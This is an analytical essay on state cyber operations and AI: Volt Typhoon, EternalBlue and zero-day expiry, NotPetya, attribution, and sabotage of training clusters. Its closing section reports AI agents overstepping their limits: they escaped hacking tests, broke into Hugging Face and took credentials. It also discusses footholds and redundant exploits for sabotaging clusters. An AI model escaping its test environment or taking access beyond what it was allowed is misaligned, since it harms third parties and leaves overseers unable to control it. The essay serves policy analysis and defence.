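Chinese officials may have been franker in private. *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024 between about a dozen American and Chinese officials. The Americans complained that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to plant access in civilian infrastructure, or how far the United States would regard this as an act of war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, then linked the intrusions to American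 military support for Taiwan. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) also reports that he made this link.

Wang did not say that China was responsible. A former American official called his remarks indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan. The Journal's sources are unnamed, and those it identifies by nationality are American. China's embassy did not answer the Journal's questions about the meeting and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander China".

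China makes similar accusations against the United States. In April 2025, Chinese police said they were pursuing three alleged American operatives over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games in Harbin, as Bodeen (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The police linked the three to the NSA and accused the agency of also attacking energy, transport and water networks in the surrounding province. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which supplies the precise time that telecommunications, banks and power grids need. These accounts come from the Chinese security services and, like Wang's remarks, are hard for outsiders to check.

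### Whether the hackers have gone

American agencies had some success in removing the group. An operation that the Justice Department announced in early 2024 cleaned hundreds of home and office routers that the hackers had used to disguise their connections. In July 2025 Kristina Walter of the NSA said that Volt Typhoon had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time and had "really failed" (TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*).

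Later findings make that sound premature. Dragos reported in February 2026 that the part of the group it tracks was still breaking into American electricity, oil and gas companies during 2025. According to Lee, quoted by SoylentNews, the hackers had now got inside the "control loop" that runs industrial processes, and took nothing that would help a competitor. This claim is more serious than his earlier one about hackers confined to an office network. Dragos has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection against such intrusions, but it also has access to the victims' systems.

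In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described how Volt Typhoon had replaced its lost routers. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group now connects through short-lived chains of hijacked devices and can build a new chain in under two minutes. The lab had notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, rail and aviation organisations, and warned that its count was incomplete. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities.

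The same research weakens one of the original arguments about the hackers' purpose. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they used these chains to steal data as well as to keep access. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for a European database of cyber incidents, calls Volt Typhoon a long-running espionage campaign that analysts believe was preparing for disruption. The campaign could serve both purposes, since a telephone company or defence contractor is worth spying on in peacetime and disabling in a war.

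### American access in Iran and Russia

The United States has reportedly done the same. In February 2016 The New York Times described Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Officials told the newspaper that the planning at its height involved thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, and that the United States placed implants in Iranian networks to prepare for an attack. It shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement. Nitro Zeus was meant to accompany bombing or replace some of it. Iran apparently did not know about the implants, so they cannot have influenced its negotiators.

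The second American case was closer to a deliberate threat. In June 2019 the same newspaper reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning and partly for use in a major conflict. National Security Council officials told the reporters they had no security concerns about publication, which suggested that Russia was meant to notice. President Trump called the story untrue and "a virtual act of Treason". If the leak was a signal, his reaction must have left Russia unsure who had sent it.

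### How access could become leverage

Hidden access gives its owner leverage over another government only if that government knows about the access, believes it would work, cannot remove it, and understands what conduct would cause the owner to use it.

American officials and companies discovered Volt Typhoon, and the United States had known about it for at least 19 months by the time Wang made his remarks. China therefore didn't have to reveal the operation itself, but a government can't count on its rival finding the right amount of evidence at the right time.

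Making the victim believe that the access would work is harder. A country can test a missile in the open and keep hundreds more, but *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) points out that a cyber capability is difficult to display and may become useless once the victim repairs the flaw it depends on. Access to a network is also only part of an attack. Sandworm spent months inside the Ukrainian companies' networks before it cut the power. A victim might reasonably discount the threat from a foothold in a utility's office computers.

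The attacker could prove to a government that it has hidden access by naming the systems it has entered, but this would also show the government where to look for the access and remove it. More convincing proof makes removal easier. The time it takes for the attacker to lose the capability varies, but the owner of a system has a strong reason to act quickly once warned.

An attacker can partly avoid this by having many footholds and revealing only that some exist. Suppose it has 100, and the victim has a 95 per cent chance of finding and removing each one. If the outcomes are independent, about five survive on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4 per cent. With three footholds, that chance falls to 14 per cent. Assuming independence favours the attacker, because investigators who recognise a method in one place will search for it everywhere. Still, the calculation suggests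 why such leverage is more plausible against national infrastructure with thousands of operators than against a single training cluster, whose owner can concentrate its whole security team on one site. Even a few surviving footholds in a grid could cause alarm.

Even an attacker that keeps its access has to explain what would make it act. In Geneva the Americans understood that the subject was Taiwan, but Wang apparently did not specify whether China would respond to arms sales, to a change in diplomatic policy, or only to American forces joining a war. The United States could stay out of a war but continue the other two, or misjudge which one would trigger a response. MAIM has a similar problem because an intelligence recursion is hard to define, although a naval intervention is at least easy to see.

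There is little sign that the warning changed American policy. In the months after the meeting, senior Trump administration officials talked of more offensive cyber operations against China. But the real test has not come, because no president has had to decide whether to defend Taiwan while officials warned of blackouts at home.

### Whether planting access is unlawful

Governments generally tolerate political espionage in peacetime. The European technology-policy think tank interface distinguishes such espionage from more aggressive operations such as Volt Typhoon. This distinction is unclear in law because legal tests depend mainly on an operation's effects, and dormant access has hardly any.

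Most NATO allies would therefore probably not count planting access as a violation of sovereignty, judging by ComplexDiscovery's summary. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether installing malware or a back door violates sovereignty if nothing else happens. France goes further and holds that any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state may violate its sovereignty, and the African Union regards such access as unlawful. China would find it awkward to argue for the permissive view, since it asserts strict national control over its own digital infrastructure, as *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) notes.

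Prohibited intervention requires coercion, and access that a government knows nothing about does not coerce it. The access becomes coercive if the intruder mentions it while demanding a different policy on Taiwan. A clear enough warning could also break the rule against threats of force, if using the access would itself be unlawful force. A state therefore has no leverage while its access stays secret, and trying to gain leverage weakens its legal position. Wang's ambiguity may have been useful because it is hard to accuse a government of making a threat when it has not admitted or demanded anything.

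The Americans' phrase "act of war" is not defined in the UN Charter. If they meant that planting access is already an armed attack, the reports about Iran and Russia would be embarrassing. The Manual's experts took the narrower view that malware set to go off by itself, under conditions likely to occur, could amount to an imminent armed attack if its effects would be grave enough. Malware that needs a command to go off is only a capability until its owner decides to attack. The victim may remove it at any time, and may respond with retorsion in any case.

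### Access to AI companies

Most of the public evidence about AI concerns theft. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports that in September 2026 three American agencies drew attention to Chinese companies' distillation campaigns, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Distillation does not require breaking into anything. Another Chinese group entered the networks of three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024, which CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* presents as spying. Such laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, but the article does not report that the hackers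 reached any of these machines.

Evidence of preparation for disruption is less direct. CISA warned that Volt Typhoon's access could allow it to manipulate heating and cooling in server rooms, and the group's known victims include technology companies and power utilities. None of these accounts identifies a training cluster as a target. If investigators found the group in a utility that supplied a cluster, they would probably not know whether the group was targeting the AI company, a nearby military base or the city.

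Investigators would also find it harder to tell sabotage from spying at an AI company than they did with Volt Typhoon. A water company has few secrets worth five years of effort, so a long intrusion there suggests sabotage, but any rival would want an AI company's model weights and research. Stolen diagrams of a cluster would be weak evidence of either motive, because they could help an engineer build a copy or a saboteur plan an attack. Access to the training software would be similarly ambiguous, since an intruder could use it to copy the model or corrupt it. Access to the controls for pumps and chillers would be stronger evidence of sabotage, because it offers a spy almost nothing.

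This is especially a problem for MAIM, which needs states to watch one another's projects closely. A government with enough access to recognise an intelligence recursion in a rival's project could often interfere with it too. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it could not tell whether the intruder was only observing, and might be reassured by what he saw, or was waiting for an order to sabotage the project.

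In a crisis the owner would have to decide quickly. Suppose an American company finds Chinese access to its cluster during a confrontation over AI, and the training run then stops. Large runs have stopped about every three hours without any attack. If such stops occur at random, the chance of at least one within three hours of the discovery is 63 per cent, and one within a day is almost certain. Officials who had just learned of the intrusion might well mistake an ordinary chip failure for the start of an attack.

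Removing the intruder can also increase the danger of an attack. China would know it was about to lose access that it might have spent years acquiring, and might use it while it still could. American officials who expected this would have a reason to strike first, perhaps at the networks they thought the command would come from. This could happen even if neither government had planned an attack before the intrusion was discovered.

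The owner has a safer option if it has prepared. It can disconnect the power and cooling controls from outside networks, have staff operate them by hand, and save a checkpoint before removing anything. This might delay training by a day, but an order to the malware would then probably arrive too late to damage the equipment, and the government would have time to find out why the run had stopped.

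## EternalBlue: how quickly a cyber weapon stops working

Hidden access to a network is of little use unless the attacker also has a program that works at the time of the attack. Such programs often depend on a software flaw that somebody may fix before then. The best-known example is EternalBlue, which the NSA used to break into Windows computers for more than five years. Its history shows why a government cannot stockpile cyber weapons the way it stockpiles missiles, and why a cyber weapon can remain dangerous after its owner has lost it.

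### From secret tool to public weapon

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the people who used it marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it leaked. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes one former employee who feared that if a target turned the tool against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

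The agency kept the flaw anyway. The American government had introduced a process in 2010 for deciding which flaws to keep and which to disclose. But Schneier notes in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that outsiders don't know whether every flaw goes through this process or whether anyone reviews the decisions later.

The Shadow Brokers, the group whose leak also revealed the name fast16, stole EternalBlue from the NSA. When the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April, and in May attackers used a modified version to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine, although the patch had been available for two months. According to an article reposted on malware.news, the NSA had not told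 the public how serious the flaw was. In June, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue.

### What makes a cyber weapon expire

*A Matter of Time* (Smeets, 2018) argues that cyber weapons lose their ability to cause harm at a different speed from other weapons, and for different reasons. How long a cyber weapon keeps working depends on the flaw it exploits, the access it needs and its payload (the part that does the damage), as well as on the attacker and the defender. EternalBlue began to lose its effectiveness because the attacker could not keep it secret, and it stopped working first against defenders who installed updates promptly.

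The payload can stop working while the flaw used to deliver it is still exploitable. Stuxnet's first version would have become useless if Iran had rearranged its centrifuges, even if nobody had found the code.

Using a cyber weapon exposes it only if the victim notices the intrusion and works out which flaw the attacker used. The software's maker then has to write a fix. The NSA could use EternalBlue for years because it was spying, and successful spying gives the target little reason to investigate. An owner whose training cluster stops working is much more likely to look for the cause, so EternalBlue's years of use are weak evidence of how often a state could repeat an act of sabotage.

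Smeets concludes that the short life of cyber weapons benefits great powers and requires a different way of funding the weapons. To maintain such a capability, a state must keep paying for replacements, which is easier for a rich state.

### How long flaws stay secret

The best data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from RAND, an American research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained a private research group's records, covering 2002 to 2016, of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). They count an exploit as dead when someone outside the group discovers and discloses any of the flaws it needs.

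*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimates survival for 127 of the exploits it studied. They lasted 6.9 years on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for that average of 5.39 to 8.84 years. Individual exploits varied much more. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, half no more than five years, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the operating system made a statistically significant difference, although the sample may have been too small to detect one. A government therefore has little basis for choosing flaws that will last.

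Ablon and Bogart also estimate that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year, whereas an average life of 6.9 years implies more than 13 per cent. The two calculations use different samples, and the one behind the lower figure includes exploits that had stopped working on current software because developers had rewritten the code, without anyone reporting a flaw. An attacker can't use those exploits either if the target keeps its software up to date. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that rewriting was the most common reason exploits stopped working, but in the records security patches outnumber rewrites by 69 to 21.

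Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and possibly unusual, and records when flaws became public, not when a rival agency found them in secret. This probably makes the estimates too optimistic for a saboteur, since a government that secretly discovers a flaw can protect its own clusters without telling anyone.

### A weapon prepared two years ahead

If a flaw is equally likely to come to light in every year of its life, the probability that it survives for t years is:

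S(t) = e^(−t/6.9)

This gives a single flaw a 0.87 probability of surviving one year and a 0.75 probability of surviving two. Stuxnet used four zero-days. If an attack needs four flaws and each survives independently, the probability that all four last two years is the two-year figure raised to the fourth power, or about 0.31. The table also shows the probabilities if the attacker holds interchangeable flaws for each of the four steps.

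| What the attacker holds | Still works after one year | Still works after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw, for an attack that needs one | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Four flaws, all needed | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Two alternatives for each of four steps | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Three alternatives for each of four steps | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, though Ablon and Bogart found that it fitted their data reasonably well. Some of their exploits already combined several flaws, so a single flaw may last longer than 6.9 years on average. But the calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps its access, that the target's equipment stays the same and that one discovery does not lead to others.

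Even so, the table shows that zero-day expiry is mostly a problem of money. A state with twelve suitable flaws has a much better chance than one with four. Ablon and Bogart found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and they think a few spares may be enough. But finding three independent ways through every step of an attack on a particular cluster could be much harder than their general figures suggest.

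### Why proof is expensive

Proving knowledge of a secret flaw shows a rival what to repair, just as proving hidden access does. Bahrami and colleagues call this the "signaling paradox" of cyber weapons. They also quote a 2017 Pentagon advisory panel's warning that nobody can store such weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed".

The table can be used to estimate how much a demonstration would reduce a state's ability to attack later. Suppose a state holds two alternatives for each step and proves its ability by revealing one complete set of four flaws. If the rival repairs those and finds nothing else, the chance that the state still has a working flaw for every step two years later falls from 0.77 to 0.31. With three alternatives for each step, the chance would fall only from 0.94 to 0.77. The state could instead demonstrate an unrelated flaw on a harmless target, but that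 would prove only general skill, not that it could reach the rival's cluster.

This fits the argument in *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes benefit from revealing secret capabilities. They are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it. A large stock of software flaws helps with the first condition. The second is harder to meet against an AI company, which can rewrite its own software and take a vulnerable machine offline the same day, than against a power utility whose equipment is decades old.

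Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence* the further danger that a revealed technology may spread. EternalBlue is an extreme case because the thieves published a working tool, whereas a government would try to reveal as little as possible. But enough detail to verify a cyber weapon may also be enough to copy it.

### Repairs that nobody installs

A rival that is told what to fix may still not fix it. WannaCry spread through organisations that had not installed a free patch, and Ablon and Bogart found 13 exploits for flaws they call "immortal", in products whose makers no longer issued patches. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in November 2026 that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

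These cases are less encouraging for a saboteur than they look. WannaCry's makers could profit from any careless owner, because they did not need to reach a particular computer. A state that wants to stop one training run needs that cluster's owner, or somebody the owner depends on, to be careless. The company's servers are probably unpromising targets. Pumps, chillers and substations are more promising, because operators are reluctant to interrupt them for an update.

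### What AI has changed

RAND's data end in March 2016, before language models could find flaws or write exploits. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the kinds of flaws people find.

AI tools that find software flaws can shorten a cyber weapon's life. In July 2025, Google announced that its flaw-finding AI system, Big Sleep, had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were preparing to use. The attackers apparently lost this zero-day before ever using it. TechRepublic's *Google's Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit* reports that Google's analysts had noticed signs of the coming attack but could not identify the flaw themselves.

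Attackers have gained from AI as well. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. In November, Google described exploit_agent, a system found on an unsecured server. The system compares a program's code before and after a patch, infers what the patch repaired, then writes an attack and launches it without human approval. The server also held stolen data, but according to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google did not establish that the system's own exploits were used to steal it.

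Patches are easier for AI to analyse than whole programs because they contain much less code. After two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, became public in August 2026, researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day, according to YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026). TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign launched four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations. RAND's 22-day median is not directly comparable, because it covers developers working on flaws that nobody had described for them. The comparison still suggests that owners now have much less time to install a patch.

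TechRadar also reports that Google counted an average of at least 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The count includes only zero-days that somebody has detected, so the increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. Attackers can no longer rely on these flaws against careful targets.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's skill at cyberattacks by how long a person would need to do the same task. According to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, newer models carried out attacks that would take a person about three hours, while the institute had forecast one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, at its release, could carry out attacks that would take a person 30 minutes. The newer models did even better when the institute raised its usual limit on how much text they could produce. These results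 show how quickly attackers could replace a lost weapon, but they don't measure how long the replacement would keep working.

There appears to be no comparable public study of secret flaws in the AI period. If AI halved their average life to 3.45 years, the chance that four necessary flaws all survived two years would fall from 0.31 to 0.10. With three alternative flaws for each of the four steps, the chance that every step still had a working flaw would fall from 0.94 to 0.70. The real drop could be larger, because a model that searches a whole program may find several flaws at once, including the spares. AI companies are well placed to run such searches because they can use their strongest models on their own software before anyone else has access to those models.

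Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition. He sells such defences, but his argument in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) is plausible, because developers can eventually use AI to find flaws before they release a program. Until then, attackers can also find new flaws faster, so a government may rely less on a stock of old weapons and more on its ability to produce new ones. But Google's researchers say the automated tools they have seen "trade stealth for velocity", which would suit an overt cyberattack better than covert sabotage.

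### What a state could promise

Two years before an attack, the target cluster may not exist yet. Its owner may not have chosen the chips, cooling system or site, and the training software will keep changing. Suppose the attacker has three alternatives for every step, which gives it a 0.94 chance of still having a way in. If there is also a 50 per cent chance each year that a change to the cluster makes the payload useless, the whole weapon has a 0.23 chance of working after two years. If the payload is aimed at a substation, where the chance of such a change is 5 per cent each year, the weapon has a 0.85 chance of working. These rates of change are invented, but they show why the age of the equipment may matter more than the number of zero-days.

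The attacker can improve these odds by updating the weapon as the cluster changes. To do this, it needs ongoing visibility into the project, which it could lose at any time, and enough warning of changes to adapt the payload before the run ends.

A well-funded state could therefore credibly promise to keep looking for ways into a rival's AI projects, and to cause some disruption within months of deciding to act. It could make a more specific promise about a power or cooling system it already knew and the owner was unlikely to replace. It could not reliably promise, two years ahead, to halt a particular training run in a particular week, let alone keep the cluster offline for months.

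## NotPetya: spillover and the problem of naming the attacker

A cyber weapon can reach computers its owner never meant to hit. On 27 June 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through their accounting software and spread within hours to firms around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia for the attack in February 2018. A state that sabotaged an AI project could also harm hospitals, banks and its own allies, and the victim might blame the wrong country.

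### From tax software to the world's ports

About 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses paid their taxes with a program called M.E.Doc, made by the local firm Intellect Service. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that the hackers stole an employee's password, exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years, and hid back doors in the program's updates. They used the back doors to deliver malware that demanded a ransom for the victims' files. The demand was a disguise, because the victims could never have recovered the data.

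The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. From there the malware spread through the company's global network and paralysed 17 of its 76 port terminals. Cranes could not load or unload ships, and employees took bookings over WhatsApp and Gmail. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but needed nearly two months to recover fully.

The malware had wiped about 150 servers that controlled who could use which Maersk systems. Maersk had relied on these servers to restore one another and had not expected to lose them all at once. It was also lucky that one copy of their data survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. An AI company that kept every checkpoint on connected machines would risk losing them all at once too.

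Maersk put its costs at $250 million to $300 million. The drug maker Merck lost $870 million and had to interrupt production of vaccines and other products. FedEx lost $400 million and the snack maker Mondelēz nearly $190 million. The White House estimated total losses at $10 billion. These four companies account for only about $1.7 billion of that, so if the estimate is right, less prominent victims bore most of the damage. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts rejected this argument, and the two sides settled in 2024.

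Steinberg and colleagues believe that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case some of the damage abroad was intentional. But the malware also hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's largest state-owned companies, and Russia is very unlikely to have intended that.

### Why it spread and Stuxnet's damage did not

NotPetya combined EternalBlue, the stolen NSA tool, with a program that recovers passwords from a computer's memory. An administrator's password let it spread to computers that already had the patch against EternalBlue, so one office that had not installed the patch could endanger a whole company. Maersk's technical staff had warned that the network had too few internal barriers. They had planned and budgeted a redesign, but it did not count towards the bonuses of the executives responsible, and nobody carried it out.

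The security firm ESET found that the back door in M.E.Doc sent the attackers each company's tax number, so they could have chosen their victims one by one. Instead they released malware that spread by itself and destroyed data wherever it arrived.

Stuxnet also infected computers worldwide, but its sabotage code left equipment outside Natanz alone, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. In an operation discovered in 2020, hackers whom the United States linked to Russian foreign intelligence hid a back door in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the hackers then broke into only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. They were spying, but a saboteur could choose targets the same way. Thousands of bystanders would still have to find out whether they were among the targets.

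A cyberweapon that spares bystanders is harder to build, because its makers need detailed knowledge of the target. It is also harder to disown. Analysts used numbers in Stuxnet's code to identify Natanz as the target, which led them to suspect the governments most hostile to Iran's nuclear programme. Malware that worked only on one AI company's cluster would similarly reveal whom its makers wanted to stop, and few governments would have both the motive and the skill to build it.

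### Who shares an AI company's systems

A training cluster may have its own building, but many of its suppliers also serve other customers. The table shows how far the effects of different kinds of sabotage would probably spread.

| What the saboteur interferes with | Who else depends on it | Probable reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training software or checkpoints inside the company | Hardly anyone | Stays inside the target |
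| Cooling controls at a dedicated site | Other sites with the same make of controller | Stays inside if the malware checks where it is |
| One shipment of chips | Whoever buys them second-hand | Mostly stays inside |
| A model already in public use | The company's customers | Spreads to the customers |
| The management system of a shared cloud | Hospitals, banks and government agencies | Spreads to other tenants |
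| Public training data | Any developer who collects it | May reach the attacker's own laboratories |
| A public software library | Most AI developers | Spreads worldwide |
| A chip maker's designs or standard software | All its customers | Spreads worldwide |

The first three are the most discriminating, but they require an insider, a way into the company or control over a delivery. A software library is easier to reach because outsiders contribute to it. But American and Chinese laboratories use many of the same libraries, and so do hospitals that analyse scans. A careful AI company may also keep using an older version that it has tested, in which case the sabotage would miss it and hit less careful users.

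Chip factories are an extreme case of spillover. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, along with processors for phones and many other products. A state that disrupted its production would delay AI projects in the rival country, in allied countries and probably at home. This gives states a reason not to attack, but that reason will weaken if the United States and China come to depend on separate chip makers.

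Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and data sets for other developers, has a role in AI somewhat like Intellect Service's in Ukraine. If a saboteur altered a popular model there, developers in many countries would download it. After an intrusion in July 2026, the company reported that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and had verified that the software it distributes was clean.

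Spillover also weakens the legal case for sabotage. Even if sabotage were a lawful countermeasure against a rival that broke a treaty on training runs, the law would excuse only the harm to that rival. A third state whose hospitals lost their servers would have its own claim against the saboteur.

### What it means to name an attacker

Attribution can be technical, political or legal. Technical attribution identifies the computers, code and people behind an operation. Political attribution is a government's decision to accuse someone, which requires confidence and a reason to speak. Legal attribution determines whether the conduct counts as a state's own. A victim may know which hacker attacked it and still be unable to show that a state is responsible. Benjamin Brake, quoted in Roll Call's *The Law of Cyber Self-Defense Is Far From Clear* (2015), warned that people who consider attribution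 solved overlook the legal part.

The 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the main tests. A state is responsible for everything its organs do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders. So if Russian military intelligence officers released NotPetya, the release was Russia's act, and Russia could not excuse itself by saying they had let it spread too far. A state is also responsible for what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

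The International Court of Justice interprets "control" narrowly. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contras it supported, because the evidence did not show that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control of an armed group, but the court declined to adopt it in 2007. Under the court's test, a government could pay hackers and supply their tools without being legally responsible for a particular attack on a cluster.

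No agreed standard of proof applies when a government decides how to respond. The commentary to the 2001 articles says that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If it blames the wrong country, the countermeasure is unlawful, and the innocent state may respond with countermeasures. The Tallinn Manual is more lenient about self-defence, which it would judge by what the state could reasonably have known at the time.

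### How long an accusation takes

Ukraine's security service accused Russia of NotPetya within four days. The United States and Britain did so on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) calls even this delayed accusation an unusual step and reports that the White House promised "international consequences". The United States imposed sanctions the following month.

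Other accusations have been much faster or slower. The American government took 25 days to blame North Korea for wiping computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014. It took 983 days to publicly accuse Russian military intelligence of disrupting the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. These periods include time spent deciding whether to make an accusation public. According to The Washington Post, the CIA had already concluded in November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya.

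If someone sabotaged a 100-day training run on its first day, an accusation that came as quickly as the one in the Sony case would arrive while the run was still under way. If it took as long as the NotPetya accusation, the company could have finished that run and one more by then. A victim that wanted to respond in time to save the project would often have to rely on incomplete evidence.

That evidence may also be false. Olympic Destroyer, the malware used at the Olympics, took down the organisers' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing systems. It contained a record of the tools supposedly used to build it, which matched malware from North Korea. Some analysts saw links to China. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, then found that the record did not fit the rest of the code, so somebody must have forged it. Anyone who blamed North Korea in the first few weeks would have been relying on evidence the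 attackers had planted.

Hurel and Mott note that technical attribution has become faster and more precise, although states can still hide behind proxies. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, may reverse some of this progress. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that agents make attribution more complex and more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals. Investigators have traditionally recognised hackers partly by their habits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the agents in one attack displayed "clumsy behaviors that no human would choose" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, Bloomberg). Such behaviour may reveal that an agent carried out the attack, and perhaps which model it used, but rival governments can run the same model.

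The developer of an AI model used in an attack may have better evidence of who the attacker was. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for a hacking campaign. Anthropic could examine records of how the hackers had used Claude, but a government that ran a model on its own computers would leave no such records with anyone else.

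### Four days in July 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance analysed an intrusion at Hugging Face that took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. The intruder had obtained passwords and other credentials, along with a limited set of internal data. The company had informed the police but did not know who was responsible or which model had powered the agents.

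OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had escaped from a test of how well the company's models could hack and were looking for the answers. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led it to investigate its agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because the intruder had used them.

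Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. Even then, the two companies' explanations of how the agents had got in differed significantly, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Before the admission, it was reasonable to suspect a foreign attacker. On 20 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still spoke of catching the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes American alarm at the release of a powerful Chinese model the previous week. An official looking for a culprit might well have suspected China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed that an American model had in fact attacked an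 American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model.

No government appears to have accused another in those four days, and identifying an attacker usually takes longer than that. A mistaken accusation would probably have led to sanctions or cancelled talks, which a government can reverse with some embarrassment. The intrusion had destroyed nothing important, so it gave nobody a plausible right to use force. The danger would have been greater if the United States had already prepared to answer interference with its AI industry by sabotaging Chinese clusters. If it had wrongly blamed China and done so before OpenAI's admission, Chinese officials would have seen an unprovoked attack.

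A Chinese denial might not have helped. If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it had attacked Hugging Face, it would have said no and believed it. Similarly, Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations as early as April, but the company found out only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 tests. A government could also sincerely but wrongly deny that its laboratories were responsible for an attack.

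OpenAI and Hugging Face resolved the matter quickly because they were willing to compare evidence. American and Chinese investigators would have to reveal details of their networks to do the same, and each side might suspect the other of using the exchange to spy.

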